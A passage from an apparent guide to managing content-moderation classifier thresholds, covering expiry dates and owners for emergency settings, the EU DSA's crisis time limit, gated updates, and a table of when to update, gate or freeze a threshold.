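In moderation, precision can stay steady while the system fails, as in the earlier example where harmful requests double and users reword them. Before concluding that a threshold has settled, the operator also needs stable audit estimates of the harmful requests the classifier misses.

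Emergency settings need an expiry date as well as an exit condition. With an expiry date, someone has to produce new evidence to keep the setting. Without an expiry date, the setting stays until someone decides to remove it, and the people responsible may be busy with the next emergency. Meta's lowered thresholds of October 2023 lasted at least eight weeks and perhaps more than a year.

Article 36 of the EU's Digital Services Act offers a precedent for time limits on emergency measures. It lets the European Commission require very large platforms to take emergency action in a crisis. DSA Observatory's *The DSA’s crisis approach* notes that this can include changes to content moderation, and suggests that lawmakers may have added a time limit in response to criticism from civil society groups. The text reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*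 limits the required actions to three months and requires the Commission to weigh their urgency against their effect on people's rights. Three months is the maximum for governments acting in a crisis, and a moderation team could reasonably start with a limit of two weeks.

Each emergency setting also needs a named owner, who can end it early, renew it with stated reasons, or restore the old threshold. Otherwise the engineers and the policy team may each assume the other is watching it. The owner shouldn't let the old threshold return automatically if the classifier has changed in the meantime, because that threshold may no longer give the same error rates.

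### Choosing between an update, a gate and a freeze

Between letting a threshold adapt freely and freezing it, an operator can gate each update with a test. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a method for language models that choose among fixed options, updates the model only when labelled data show a gain on new traffic and no loss on earlier kinds. For a threshold, the second condition can be too strict. In case A, raising the threshold to 3.4 is right for current traffic but would lower recall on the old reference set from 69% to 54%. A gate should therefore use recent traffic to weigh false positives against false negatives, and older data to enforce the minimum recall. If that minimum is 60%, the gate will still reject 3.4, and people must decide whether the minimum matters more than the improvement on current traffic.

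The table matches each condition to an action. If several conditions apply, a full freeze takes priority over a one-way freeze, and either takes priority over an automatic update.

| Condition | Action | What must happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Enough recent labels, a known cause that the rule handles correctly, and error rates within their limits | Update | The rule runs until another condition applies |
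| Known cause, but the rule would respond wrongly or the change is large | Gate | A person proposes a threshold, which must pass on fresh labels |
| Unexplained alarm | One-way freeze | An audit finds the cause, or people decide by a set date |
| Suspected attack | One-way freeze | The classifier catches the attack's prompts, and audited misses return to normal |
| Safety case or evaluation relied on the threshold | One-way freeze | A new evaluation supports the proposed threshold |
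| Too few labels in one language or category | Full freeze for that group | The number of labels reaches the total set in advance |
| New classifier version | Full freeze | A threshold for the new version passes the gate |
| New reviewer guidelines | Full freeze | The window holds only new labels, and someone has reviewed the target |
| Broken or delayed labelling | Full freeze | Reviewers clear the backlog, and a second reviewer confirms a random sample |
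| Emergency setting in force | Full freeze with an expiry date | The owner renews it with evidence or restores a tested threshold |
| Harm too rare and severe for windowed precision | Full freeze with no end date | People change the threshold only after new tests |
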